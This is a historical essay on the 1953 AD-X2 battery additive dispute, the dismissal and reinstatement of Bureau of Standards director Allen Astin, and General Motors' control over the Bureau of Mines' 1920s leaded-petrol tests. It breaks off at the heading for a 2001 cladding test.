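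If the powder had worked as Ritchie predicted, the panel should have easily identified the treated batteries. A judge who knew that five of the ten were treated would sort them all correctly by guessing only once in 252 attempts on average, so even one perfect sorting would have been impressive. The panel could not tell the groups apart. According to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024), Astin later testified that Ritchie could not either. On 11 July the Bureau reported that the additive had no beneficial effect.

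Ritchie rejected the result because of a dispute over adding water to the batteries. His procedure called for removing acid and adding water whenever a battery's specific gravity rose above 1.280. Astin objected that the powder made the liquid slightly denser, so treated cells would reach the limit sooner and get more water, making the comparison unfair. NIST says the two sides agreed a few days before the test to raise the limit to 1.325 and to add water to all the cells on a circuit if a certain share of them passed it. Nobody wrote this down, and Ritchie denied having agreed. He called the change a "ruinous deviation" and listed nine others.

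The letters partly support Ritchie's objection. In his reply of 26 May he insisted on the limit of 1.280 and said that he and Astin had already agreed on it. The charging records show most cells above that figure by the morning of 5 June, so the objection was not trivial. But both treated and untreated cells had exceeded the limit, and on 6 June the staff added the same 60 millilitres of water to each cell in both groups, besides topping up individual cells. The objection could save the case for AD-X2 only if over-strong acid had eliminated a large benefit and left no trace of it. Ritchie's representative was there throughout, and by the Bureau's account Ritchie never asked it to stop the test.

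The Bureau behaved less well towards one of its critics, writing to his superior about his criticism of it. Keith Laidler, a young chemist at the Catholic University of America, had become Ritchie's consultant after Randall's death and had called for the withdrawal of Circular 504. After an argument at a meeting in July 1952, Laidler complained that Astin had threatened to speak to his department head. Two days after the meeting, one of Astin's associate directors wrote to the department head about the "serious" disagreement and enclosed Laidler's papers. The associate director said that Laidler had no objection.

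### The tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology

O'Connor, the Senate staff member, asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for an independent test. The professor in charge, Harold Weber, had already run some experiments on AD-X2 and was an unpaid adviser to the Senate committee. MIT invited the Bureau to take part, but Astin declined because he thought Ritchie's supporters would more readily believe a bad result if the Bureau was not involved.

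Weber's team compared cells with and without AD-X2 in very dilute acid, of a strength found only in batteries that are flat or nearly so. It found that the treated cells differed in eight ways, including smaller gas bubbles during charging, lower operating temperatures, and greater capacity and charging efficiency. The team delivered its report on 16 December 1952.

Two days later, the Senate committee issued a press release with a commentary by Laidler, who said the tests showed "beyond reasonable doubt" that AD-X2 was valuable. He suggested that impurities in the powder acted as a catalyst, and wrote that the Bureau's scientists were psychologically incapable of giving AD-X2 a fair trial. To newspaper readers, it appeared that two of the country's best laboratories had reached opposite conclusions about the product.

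MIT had drawn no conclusion about whether the battery additive AD-X2 was useful, as its provost, Julius Stratton, said in his covering letter. James Beattie, a member of the MIT team, wrote in the report that AD-X2 certainly affected a battery's behaviour but that he could not connect the effect with any benefit in normal use. The press release left out his comment.

The Bureau repeated the MIT measurements over the next few weeks and could confirm only one of the eight differences, the smaller bubbles. These appeared only in weak acid during slow charging, and ordinary sodium and magnesium sulfates produced them just as well, which ruled out a catalyst as the explanation. The Bureau also found slight harmful effects, such as slower charging of the negative plates. Astin told the Senate that these were too small to matter, and that he would have said the same of benefits that size.

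In June 1953, Weber told the senators that nobody could draw definite conclusions about AD-X2's commercial usefulness from his experiments, and that Laidler's interpretation was not his. He also thought the experiments did not show that the powder was useless. His testimony makes it less important that the Bureau, rather than a neutral party, was checking work that contradicted its own.

### Why treated batteries recovered

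Many of Ritchie's customers really had seen dead batteries work again. His instructions, as Martin describes them, were to clean the terminals, top up and stir the liquid, and charge the battery slowly. Each of these steps helps a neglected battery. Dirty terminals block current, and plates that have dried out cannot react. Slow charging is the standard treatment for sulfation, and few motorists or busy garages would have bothered with it without the packet's instructions.

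A weak battery can also recover temporarily without being charged. The Bureau of Standards had explained in 1931 that a normal discharge uses only 25 to 40 percent of the active material in the plates. When a battery stops turning the engine, it has often only run short of acid inside the plates. After a rest, fresh acid soaks in and the battery delivers more current.

If careful charging alone rescued seven sulfated batteries in ten, a garage that put AD-X2 into every battery would see the 70 percent success rate in the brochure, and an honest mechanic would recommend the powder. The mechanic could discover that it did nothing only by leaving some batteries untreated and charging them just as carefully. Astin said that if the Bureau had treated all the batteries in the June test instead of half, it would have repeated the experience of Ritchie's satisfied customers.

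### The fraud order

The Post Office held its fraud hearing on 13 and 14 October 1952. Astin and seven of his scientists testified, but Ritchie had gone home to California. A Post Office lawyer had offered to drop the case if Ritchie stopped selling by mail, which made up less than 1 percent of his business, but he refused. He seems to have planned to fight in court later, although the lawyer warned him that a court would expect him to have defended himself at the hearing first.

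On 24 February 1953, a month after the Eisenhower administration took office, the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent". Weeks and Edward Thye, the Republican who now chaired the Senate small business committee, supported Ritchie's petition against the order. Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield received the papers at his home on 27 February. After a morning meeting with Weeks, he suspended the order, which had lasted three days.

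None of this affected the Bureau's measurements. Weeks had acted through another department to control what followed from a finding, the last of the six points of control.

### Weeks and the dismissal

Weeks was a banker and manufacturer, and a former president of the National Association of Manufacturers. He came to office promising a better climate for business, and Ritchie's supporters sent him many letters about AD-X2. Weeks told the Senate that a company of which he was a director had bought a replacement battery for $1,300, but the old one was still running 13 months after the "AD-X2 people" worked on it. Nobody had tried the same work without the powder, so this didn't show whether the powder had helped.

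He gave the matter to an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, a former president of the Sheaffer Pen Company. Newspapers alleged that Sheaffer held a grudge against the Bureau for testing a pen, but the Bureau had never tested a Sheaffer pen. Sheaffer worked closely with Ritchie during the investigation and sent people to go through the Bureau's files. On 4 March he ordered the Bureau to stop releasing information on battery additives. The department's head of publications told the Bureau to burn its copies of Circular 504, but the two sides agreed to lock them away instead. A Bureau photographer copied the underlying data in case it disappeared.

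Astin tried to see Weeks but failed. He wrote suggesting that outside scientists review the Bureau and its work on additives, and received no answer. On 24 March Sheaffer called him in and said the secretary wanted his resignation. Astin resigned, saying that a director could not do the job properly without the secretary's full support. The president could dismiss the director at will, but no administration had asked one to resign before.

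The news broke on 31 March, the day Weeks was due to testify before Thye's committee. He gave several reasons for his actions, then and around that time:

- He wanted a change of director "in order to study and make changes" in how the Bureau operated.
- The Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place". He made this judgment, he said, as a practical man and not as a man of science.
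- The Bureau was supposed neither to approve nor to condemn products, yet its findings could keep a product off the market, end its advertising and bring a charge of fraud. If the Bureau made a mistake, a small company faced the whole power of the government.
- Ritchie's company had "suffered severely at the hands of certain bureaucrats". Weeks could not believe that its owners meant to defraud anyone, and without intent he saw no fraud.
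- The choice was his to make. "The Bureau of Standards is, I think, my responsibility," he said, for as long as he held office, and he considered it his prerogative to appoint new heads for the department's agencies.

In April he added that he and Astin had differed over "administrative viewpoint and procedure" and that he did not question Astin's integrity or competence.

The last reason on the list was legally sound, but it explains only why Weeks could remove Astin, not why he wanted to. Weeks had replaced many officials that spring, and NIST thinks he may not have realised that this post was different, which may explain why he dismissed Astin so casually. The motive is clearer, since Sheaffer recommended the dismissal at the end of an investigation into AD-X2, and Weeks defended it by complaining about the AD-X2 tests.

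Weeks's third reason deserves more respect than the newspapers gave it. A Bureau finding could ruin a company, and the company had no formal way to appeal. But Weeks could have offered Ritchie an independent review, which Astin had already asked him for, without dismissing anyone.

Editors and scientists objected most to the remark about the market place, which they took to mean that test results should suit the customers. They protested quickly and strongly, and on 17 April Weeks agreed to keep Astin on temporarily while outside scientists examined the Bureau's work.

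### Laboratory tests against experience on the road

Thye had cancelled further hearings in April, saying that they might "becloud the issue" while scientists were studying it. Physics Today's *The AD‐X2 Case* (1953) reports, in a somewhat irritated tone, that he changed his mind in June. His committee held hearings from 22 to 26 June. Ritchie testified for more than five hours and Astin for about eight. Besides Ritchie, Astin and Weber, 12 witnesses testified, six of them from military bases, and 11 of the 12 supported AD-X2.

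The main argument was over whether a laboratory could settle the question. The Republican senators thought a battery additive should be judged by how it performed in vehicles, and they had a reasonable case. Motorists wanted batteries that lasted for years, and the Post Office had asked the Bureau about a claim that AD-X2 made them last two and a half times as long, but the June 1952 test charged batteries for only four days. The Bureau also could not dismiss the powder on theory alone because, as Martin points out, battery science still relied mostly on trial and experience. Two of the six main military test sites, at Benicia in California and Aberdeen in Maryland, had reported good results.

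Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical than a road test. Cars differ in their generators, drivers and climates, all of which affect batteries. The number of batteries needed to detect an effect of a given size grows with the square of the variation among them, so if batteries varied three times as much on the road as in the laboratory, a road test would need nine times as many. The Bureau normally ran field tests only after finding an effect in the laboratory, to find out how much the effect mattered, and it had found none with AD-X2. If the powder did not change capacity, charging or the condition of the plates, it is hard to see how it could have made a battery last longer.

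Astin was willing to consider some evidence from vehicles in everyday use. He told Thye that a fleet owner would have something worth discussing if he treated half his batteries, used them in the same way as the rest and checked them all every month. The Army's trial on 200 batteries had come close to this design and found no benefit. Ritchie dismissed the trial because the Army had not followed his specifications, although he and Randall had relied on laboratory tests when they developed the product.

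The Bureau later ran a small long-term trial. In July 1953 it chose six cells at random from its own power supply, treated three with AD-X2 and put all six back into service. After ten and a half years the treated cells had on average only 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Three cells in each group are far too few to show that AD-X2 ruins batteries, and a laboratory's power supply uses batteries differently from a car. But the result does not support the idea that a long enough test would show a benefit.

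Astin therefore had the better scientific argument. A larger controlled trial in vehicles might still have been worth running, because it would have given the senators the kind of evidence they accepted. It might not have satisfied Ritchie, who had already rejected a test built around his own procedure.

### Could so many customers be wrong?

Thye repeatedly asked why businessmen with fleets of vehicles had bought AD-X2 month after month. Those "buying and rebuying can't be all fools", he said. Astin would not call them fools, and said that explaining their behaviour would take market research, which was not the Bureau's work. His colleagues had several explanations in mind, but Astin scrupulously testified only to what he knew for certain, which left the best question of the hearings without a good answer.

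A fleet manager who watches costs will usually stop buying a product that leaves the trucks stranded, so the repeat purchases suggest that these buyers' batteries did improve. But the buyers were judging the powder together with the cleaning, topping up and slow charging. They could learn from experience that the whole procedure was worth the money, but they could discover that the powder was useless only if somebody left it out, and a customer whose batteries were recovering had no reason to try that.

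The senators also heard from an unrepresentative group. Satisfied customers wrote testimonials and came to Washington, while motorists whose batteries stayed dead probably just threw them away. Even an experienced battery man, who can tell whether a battery has recovered, cannot know why without an untreated one to compare it with.

Senator Homer Ferguson suggested that the Bureau had in effect become a regulator, because the Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission acted on its findings. Astin answered that the Bureau only found facts and that the other agencies did the regulating. That was correct in law, but the Bureau had also publicised its results and let a private business group use AD-X2's name. When Ferguson pressed him, Astin said that by this reasoning the inventor of the light bulb had regulated gas lamps. The comparison is weak because the Post Office had returned mail for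 AD-X2's maker marked "Fraudulent", and the gas companies faced no such action.

Astin won the senators' respect. When he finished testifying, Thye told him he would like to have him as a friend, and Ritchie shook his hand. The hearings stopped abruptly at midday on 26 June, with Laidler and other witnesses still waiting to testify. In its final report, the committee maintained that nobody had yet settled whether AD-X2 worked.

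## How was the director reinstated, and what did the settlement cost the Bureau?

On 17 April 1953, a day before Allen Astin's forced resignation was due to take effect, Sinclair Weeks agreed to keep him on temporarily, and on 21 August Weeks reinstated him permanently. In return, the Bureau gave up some of its control over commercial testing, and Jess Ritchie went on selling AD-X2. The Bureau also lost about 2,000 staff that autumn, though for reasons that predated the battery dispute.

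### The scientists' protest

On 31 March, some 300 newspapers carried a column by Drew Pearson that blamed the dismissal on political influence. That day F. Wheeler Loomis, a former president of the American Physical Society, telephoned its current president, Enrico Fermi, and asked whether the society would respond. Many physicists disliked political campaigns. Martin quotes a colleague who told Fermi that they had to "stay out of politics but protest against injecting political or business considerations" into scientific judgments.

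The societies therefore said little about batteries. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned on science policy, protested on 4 April about the injustice to a colleague and the harm to relations between scientists and the government. Four days later the Physical Society's executive committee warned that people believed, "rightly or wrongly", that the dismissal was political, and that this belief would hurt morale and recruitment. This argument was shrewd because a politician who distrusted the Bureau's chemistry could still worry about losing its staff.

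As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff of almost 4,600 threatened to resign, according to NIST. Nobody knows how many would actually have left, but industry was short of scientists and was offering them high salaries. The danger was greatest in the divisions that developed guided missiles and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell near its target. The United States was still at war in Korea. On 13 April the associate director for ordnance, W. S. Hinman, wrote that unless someone settled the matter fairly and openly, his divisions would be "completely impotent in less than a year". Hinman had every reason to exaggerate the danger, but the government could not easily have replaced several hundred missile engineers.

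### How the visiting committee won a delay

Weeks had told the Senate on 31 March that he would get "the best brains I can" to examine the Bureau. He needed the scientists' help to keep that promise, which gave them leverage over him. He consulted Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, the private society of leading scientists that advises the government, and Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. On 3 April he asked seven scientific societies by telegram for nominees.

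Bronk and Kelly also sat on the Bureau's Visiting Committee, which was provided for in the Bureau's governing law. Its five members inspected the Bureau every year and reported to the secretary on its scientific work and equipment, but the law gave them no say in who was director. According to Martin, they had doubts about Astin and at first considered using the uproar to install someone they liked better, but changed their minds when they saw how much was at stake politically. In May their chairman, Robert Mehl, wrote that Astin was "now a symbol rather than anything else".

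The committee met Weeks on 14 April. That morning Bronk had sent him a stiff letter asking him to reverse the dismissal, at least until someone had studied the issues fully. Weeks also wanted the Academy to examine the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but Bronk refused unless Astin stayed during the review. Weeks gave way three days later. He stressed that he had not rehired Astin, and promised Astin another government job at the same grade.

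Weeks had now agreed to both outside reviews that Astin had proposed before his dismissal, and he also had to keep Astin as director. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the delay "welcome but incomplete". The Physical Society's council also wanted more. In a 1 May statement that Physics Today printed, it asked the government to accept that scientists must reach their conclusions "without shading" them under political pressure.

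### The Jeffries and Kelly committees

Zay Jeffries, a retired vice president of General Electric, chaired the Academy's committee on AD-X2. Its members included two eminent statisticians, William Cochran and Samuel Wilks, who were well qualified to judge how the Bureau had compared treated and untreated batteries. The committee examined the Bureau's public statements, the quality of its battery testing and the evidence for the maker's claims. At the committee's request, the Bureau also began a small long-term trial in its own power supply in July.

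The committee reported on 30 October 1953. It found the tests "excellent" and the data adequate to support the Bureau's position that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). It advised the Bureau not to test the powder further. Weeks had promised the Senate a new test with field trials, but he never held one.

Ritchie could fairly have objected that Bronk, whose Academy appointed the committee, had already pressed for Astin's return. The committee also mostly reviewed existing data and did not repeat the tests itself. But the main scientific question was whether the Bureau's comparisons justified its conclusion, and a committee that included Cochran and Wilks could answer that from the records.

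The second committee, under Kelly, considered whether the Bureau as a whole was meeting the country's needs. Eight professional societies nominated its other members. Its 109-page report of 15 October praised the staff and warned that the Bureau was neglecting its main job. Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee* reports that the number of people working full time on the "basic programs", the standards, measurement and testing work that Congress paid for directly, fell from 1,330 in 1950 to 1,032 in 1952. Other agencies' payments to the Bureau, most of them military, had grown more than twentyfold in 15 years. Military projects crowded the laboratories, brought secrecy and drew junior staff away with faster promotion.

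Congressman Hyde had proposed making the Bureau an independent agency, and a June editorial in Physics Today supported this if the Bureau's place in the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure. The Kelly committee disagreed, saying that no other place in the government would suit the Bureau better. This left the director under the department that had just dismissed him, and Congress passed no law to protect him or his successors. The committee also rejected a plan to put an administrator in charge of policy above the scientific director, calling it "unworkable", so a scientist remained at the head of the Bureau.

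### The reinstatement and its terms

Accounts differ on when Weeks reinstated Astin. Physics Today's *The Astin Case* (1953) and Schooley's *Allen V. Astin* date the announcement to Friday, 21 August. NIST gives 22 August in one place and cites a press release with that date, but also says the release came out the day before the newspapers reported it. The department probably gave reporters the text on Friday for Saturday's papers, so 21 August is the better date.

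Weeks decided to reinstate Astin eight weeks before the Kelly committee submitted its written report and ten weeks before the Jeffries committee did, so the finding that AD-X2 was worthless came too late to affect his decision. Martin mentions the decision after these two October reports, which could suggest that they caused it. Weeks had heard from Kelly regularly over the summer. He had also asked the Visiting Committee for a list of candidates to replace Astin, and it had unanimously recommended Astin.

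Weeks said the battery dispute had "obscured the real problem". He named three concerns, which were the Bureau's unbalanced programmes, its procedures for evaluating commercial products, and weak administration. In March he had mostly complained about the AD-X2 tests, so with the new list he could retreat without admitting a mistake. He also transferred control of the Bureau from Craig Sheaffer to James Worthy, an assistant secretary who had opposed the dismissal. Sheaffer resigned on 15 September, and Weeks became one of the Bureau's strongest supporters.

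Weeks gained some authority over commercial testing, although TIME wrote that he had "pulled back all the way". His statement, printed in Physics Today, made the secretary of commerce responsible for "all nontechnical policy and procedural matters" in evaluating commercial products. The director's responsibility would be "limited to the technical area". Weeks was following the Kelly committee, which had presented this division as a relief for the director, who "should not be required to make the decisions".

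The committee had a point. Bureau scientists had dealt clumsily with Ritchie, the senators and the National Better Business Bureau, and a cabinet member is better placed to answer to Congress for a dispute with a company. But "nontechnical" could cover many decisions. The director would still decide how many batteries to test and how to analyse the results, while the secretary could probably decide whether to accept another agency's request for a test, or whether a business group could print a product's name with the results, as Edward Condon had allowed in 1950. A secretary with those powers could prevent an unwelcome finding without changing any measurements. Weeks had therefore gained influence over two of the six points of control, what the Bureau tested and what it published. The Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products altogether.

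### AD-X2 stays on sale

On 20 August, the day before Weeks's announcement, Postmaster General Arthur Summerfield cancelled the suspended fraud order. He cited conflicting scientific testimony, satisfied users and too little proof that Ritchie had intended to deceive. The last reason was sound, because a person can sincerely believe in a product that doesn't work. Summerfield also noted that a scientific evaluation was under way, but that was a better reason to wait for the results than to cancel the order. Ritchie said he would "pour this material in every battery in the United States".

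Ritchie carried on after the Jeffries report, and in March 1954 the Federal Trade Commission charged his company with false advertising. The hearings ran to 103 sessions, and users testified in 13 cities. Some of the Bureau's scientists remembered their cross-examination by Ritchie's lawyers as brutal. In November 1955 the hearing examiner decided that the users' testimony counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and in May 1956 the full commission dismissed the complaint. The commission ruled against Ritchie only after he advertised AD-X2 as tested and approved by the government, and it ordered him to stop in 1960. He also sued the government for $2.4 million, but asked for the case to be dismissed after seeing the defence's evidence.

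The Bureau also could not easily tell the public what it had found, because its publications on battery additives stayed in an attic for years after the country's leading scientists had endorsed the work. As far as NIST could establish, nobody ever formally lifted the ban on releasing them, but it had evidently lapsed by April 1970, when the Bureau published the result of its long-term trial.

### The weapons divisions and the Los Angeles institute

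On 27 September 1953, Weeks transferred four divisions to the military on the Kelly committee's advice, without relocating their staff. Three that worked on fuzes, with about 1,600 staff, went to the Army, and a missile division in Corona, California, with about 400, went to the Navy.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | almost 4,600 | 2,800 at the end of 1954 |
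| Total funds for the year | $47.5 million in fiscal 1953 | roughly $25 million |
| Direct appropriation from Congress | $7.4 million in fiscal 1953 | $5.7 million in fiscal 1954 |

The staff figures come from NIST's *The Crucial Decade* and the dollar figures from NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*. The later total is an estimate based on the 76.6 percent of the Bureau's work that other agencies still paid for in the year after the transfer. *The Crucial Decade* says the Bureau lost more than half its budget. That seems too high, since the Kelly committee valued the transferred work at about $20 million, or roughly 42 percent of the budget.

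These losses were not all a penalty for the AD-X2 findings. In 1952, before Weeks took office, the Visiting Committee had recommended removing the weapons work, and Astin agreed with the Kelly committee that it should go. The 23 percent cut in the appropriation for fiscal 1954 is harder to interpret, because Congress considered it in the spring of 1953, during the dispute. But appropriations had been falling for several years, and the new administration was cutting spending generally.

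Military money had also made the Bureau look well funded. Representative Prince Preston complained that if Congress cut its funds, the Bureau could simply ask the Navy for a project. Losing the weapons work weakened that objection. The Commerce Department used the Kelly report to request a 26 percent budget increase for fiscal 1955. Congress granted 6 percent that year and 22 percent the next. By 1957 the appropriation was $8.4 million, almost back to its 1949 and 1950 level, not adjusted for inflation.

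The transfer also left the Bureau's staff less able to deter a later secretary from dismissing the director, a loss that the budget figures don't show. The threat to resign had been most effective in the missile and fuze divisions, because the military needed their work. After September 1953, the people in those divisions no longer worked for the Bureau.

In 1954 the Bureau gave up the Institute for Numerical Analysis, where it had built one of its first computers. The University of California at Los Angeles, which already had the institute on its campus, took it over. NIST treats this as the last stage in removing the military work, since the Navy and the Air Force paid for the whole institute. The AD-X2 affair was probably an indirect cause, because it led to the Kelly committee and so hastened the removal of military projects. But the committee had named only the fuze and missile work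 for transfer. It wanted the Bureau's other military research to continue, and it praised the applied mathematics in particular. Giving up the institute went beyond what the committee had asked for, and the institute's dependence on military money explains the loss better than the AD-X2 affair does.

### Does protest protect testers?

Martin calls the outcome "a political and institutional victory" that did not depend on the strength of the scientists' factual claims. The order of events supports him, since Weeks reinstated Astin before the Jeffries committee reported and while the Senate committee still considered the merits of AD-X2 an open question. Scientists had established that a secretary could not casually dismiss the head of a government laboratory, but they had not persuaded the government to act on the laboratory's findings.

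Martin also thinks that Astin's personality mattered, and that things might have gone differently under his predecessor, Condon, an outspoken liberal who had advised the Senate on putting atomic energy under civilian control. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for communists, called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security" without having given him a hearing. It quoted an FBI letter about his contact with an alleged spy but left out the letter's statement that there was no evidence the contact involved espionage.

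Scientists protested then too. About 150 of them, including eight Nobel laureates, held a dinner in his honour, and most press comment opposed the subcommittee. The Commerce Department and the Atomic Energy Commission both cleared him, and he stayed for three more years. But congressmen renewed the attacks in 1951, and that August he resigned, saying he could no longer afford to stay on a government salary. Two days earlier he had drafted, but apparently never sent, a memorandum to President Truman about the harm loyalty investigations were doing. A colleague, Lauriston Taylor, remembered him asking how long he could go on dragging the Bureau through the fight. NIST concludes that the attacks were a major reason for his departure, which seems right.

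Condon's case is more useful for understanding the limits of protest than the response to unwelcome findings, because nobody attacked him over a test result. His superiors already supported him, and the congressmen attacking him needed nothing from the scientists. Weeks, by contrast, had made the decision to dismiss Astin and could reverse it, and he wanted a review that only the scientists could provide.

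The 2025 dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics was closer to Astin's. On 1 August the agency reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are routine, because many employers reply after the first estimate comes out. The same day, President Donald Trump called the figures rigged, without offering evidence, and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. The law gave her a four-year term but let the president end it early. Economists and statisticians protested, including William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the job in his first term, but Trump did not reinstate her.

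The protesters in 2025 had much less leverage. Trump had made the decision himself and defended it in public, whereas in 1953 Eisenhower had left the matter to Weeks, who could back down without embarrassing the president. Trump also had not asked a scientific society for a review, which it could have refused to carry out. The Senate had some leverage because it had to confirm a successor. At the end of September the White House withdrew its first nominee, E. J. Antoni, after economists on both the left and the right had criticised him.

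In these three cases, protest seems to have worked best where the protesters could withhold something that the person in charge needed. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the displeased party in 2025 was a president rather than a company. The 2025 dismissal did not produce better job numbers, at least at first. In September 2025, under an acting commissioner from the agency's own staff, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000.

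## What happens when industry sets the terms on which a government laboratory tests?

Allen Astin's dismissal made the Bureau of Standards' battery tests front-page news. An agreement made before a test begins can control a finding with much less publicity, and without anyone needing to dismiss a tester, by settling who pays, who approves the report and who may warn the public. Such terms governed American tests of leaded petrol in the 1920s and British tests of building cladding in 2001, and an American law imposes them on safety warnings about household products.

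### General Motors and the Bureau of Mines

An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark. But with ordinary petrol, a high-compression engine under load made an alarming "knock". In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, to the petrol stopped the knock. About 0.06 percent by volume was enough. The company began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 under the name "Ethyl".

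By 1922, doctors knew that lead builds up in the body and poisons it. That October, a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets, according to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985). The official whose division would have investigated objected that experiments might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry's data. Thomas Midgley of General Motors soon told the Surgeon General that no such data existed. The service also had no money for the work, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), so the job went to the Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department.

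The Bureau of Mines had good reasons to accept General Motors' offer to pay for tests of exhaust from the new fuel. Its officials set them out in letters collected as the bureau's *Toxicity of Automobile Exhaust Gases from Anti-Knock Material* (1923). The bureau was advising on the ventilation of a road tunnel under the Hudson River and needed to know whether the fuel would make exhaust more poisonous. One of its staff had spent four years studying lead compounds, and the tests would cost the government nothing extra. In return, the company got the government's name on the results, which it needed because it expected people to dismiss a study of its own.

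The company's control over publication then grew in three steps:

- In September 1923 General Motors asked the Bureau of Mines to issue no press or progress reports during the work. The final report was to be unrestricted.
- In June 1924 General Motors added that it must see all manuscripts before publication "for comment and criticism".
- About two months later the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, newly formed to sell the product, obtained a contract requiring its "comment, criticism, and approval".

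The first condition was defensible. Arno Fieldner, who ran the Bureau of Mines' Pittsburgh station, thought Charles Kettering of General Motors was right to fear "scare headlines" before anybody knew the answer. Requiring the company's approval was harder to defend, because it meant the laboratory could publish only what the company accepted. A requirement to consider the company's comments would have left the laboratory free to publish what it liked. This distinction matters just as much in agreements on testing AI models.

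The requirement to stay silent also applied only to the Bureau of Mines. In July 1924, before the Bureau had published anything, Graham Edgar of General Motors told the American Medical Association that the tests would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust, even after long exposure.

In November 1923 the Bureau of Mines' chief chemist, S. C. Lind, objected to one concession, his colleagues' use of the term "ethyl gas" in a study meant to find out whether lead was harmful. Fieldner replied that he had deliberately avoided the word "lead" because it might "prejudice somewhat against its use" if a letter reached the newspapers. He promised that the published report would use the correct term. The report did use it, but its title was *Exhaust Gases From Engines Using Ethyl Gasoline* (Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues, 1924).

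### What the animals showed

Royd Sayers, who led the study, summarised it at a conference in May 1925. His team put monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons in a chamber with diluted exhaust from an engine burning leaded petrol. They did this 188 times over about eight months, for three or six hours each time. The animals grew as well as unexposed ones and showed no symptoms of lead poisoning. The chemists found no stored lead in the animals they analysed.

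In late October 1924, before the team had published these results, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some of them raving, and 35 more fell seriously ill. The plant made the concentrated additive. On 31 October the Bureau of Mines announced that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". The *New York Times* ran the headline "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas".

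Kovarik (2005) writes in *Ethyl* that General Motors had told the government it was time to release the report. Sayers said that the public was demanding information and suspected his agency of hiding it. Both accounts may be true. The announcement was about dilute lead in exhaust, but the workers had been poisoned by the concentrated liquid, so the tests were not relevant to their deaths.

The Bureau of Mines did refuse one request. On 3 November Midgley telephoned Sayers to say that the manufacturers had decided to stop production for 90 days, and asked the Bureau to tell them in writing that stopping would achieve nothing. Lyon (1924), the Bureau's acting director, told Midgley that advising manufacturers to keep making the product was outside the Bureau's work, and that its press statement had gone as far as it could justify.

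Other scientists attacked the design of the tests. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, noted that the chamber was well ventilated and that the staff had not let lead dust accumulate in it. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected that the exhaust in the chamber was too dilute to represent a garage. Sayers had aimed for the amount of lead that accompanies 4 parts of carbon monoxide per 10,000 parts of air. Henderson had measured about 1 part of carbon monoxide per 10,000 in New York's streets, but 10 or 12 in garages.

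The team had measured 0.0045 milligrams of lead per cubic foot of chamber air, and Henderson estimated that a man breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. On those figures, a person would inhale about 0.2 milligrams of lead in a day on a busy street and 1.6 milligrams or more in a day in a garage. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning eventually. Not all inhaled lead stays in the body, but poisoning was still a realistic danger for garage workers.

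The team's later results were less comforting. It ran the chamber on petrol with five times the usual dose, and after six months without cleaning, the floor dust was 10.5 percent lead. Some animals exposed for six hours at a time stored lead, as did animals whose skin the team treated with ordinary leaded petrol, even when they could not breathe the fumes. Sayers reported these results publicly in 1925, so the approval clause did not keep unwelcome data secret. David Edsall, a Harvard dean, called the dust the only available evidence of what might happen in garages and thought the hazard had been "perfectly clearly" shown.

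Hamilton also complained to the Surgeon General that workers would always doubt a reassuring result that General Motors had paid for. By accepting the money, the Bureau of Mines had damaged its own credibility even where its measurements were sound.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

At the end of the conference, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a panel of university scientists. The panel examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers in Ohio. After seven months, it reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, as long as regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use. It also warned that wider use over many years might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged Congress to fund continued government research.

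Rosner and Markowitz say that this never happened and that the Ethyl corporation and its scientists did the later studies. The Bureau of Mines addressed its final report, Sayers, Yant and colleagues' *Experimental studies on the effect of ethyl gasoline and its combustion products* (1927), to General Motors and the Ethyl corporation. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the lead industry delayed limits on lead in petrol for 50 years, largely because it was the main funder of lead research and relied on the scientists it funded to interpret the results.

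The panel's warning proved correct. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) describes leaded petrol as a catastrophe for global health. The fuel lowered the intelligence of millions of children and contributed to early deaths from heart and kidney disease in millions of adults. The United States took it off the market by 1986, and the last countries have since followed.

The contract was only partly to blame. The Bureau of Mines looked for obvious poisoning in animals over some months, and a fully independent laboratory in 1924 would probably also have missed a loss of intelligence in children. The university panel, which General Motors had not hired, did not recommend a ban either, but it said plainly what it could not rule out. Interior Secretary Hubert Work admitted to the conference that the public had taken a Bureau of Mines progress report as final.

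The Bureau of Mines could have refused the terms. Henderson had turned down a similar offer from General Motors because he wanted "a greater degree of freedom of investigation". The Bureau also had bargaining power because the company wanted the government's name on the study. But if the talks had failed, there might have been no government study at all, because the Public Health Service had no money for one and no law required the company to pay.

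### The cladding test of 2001

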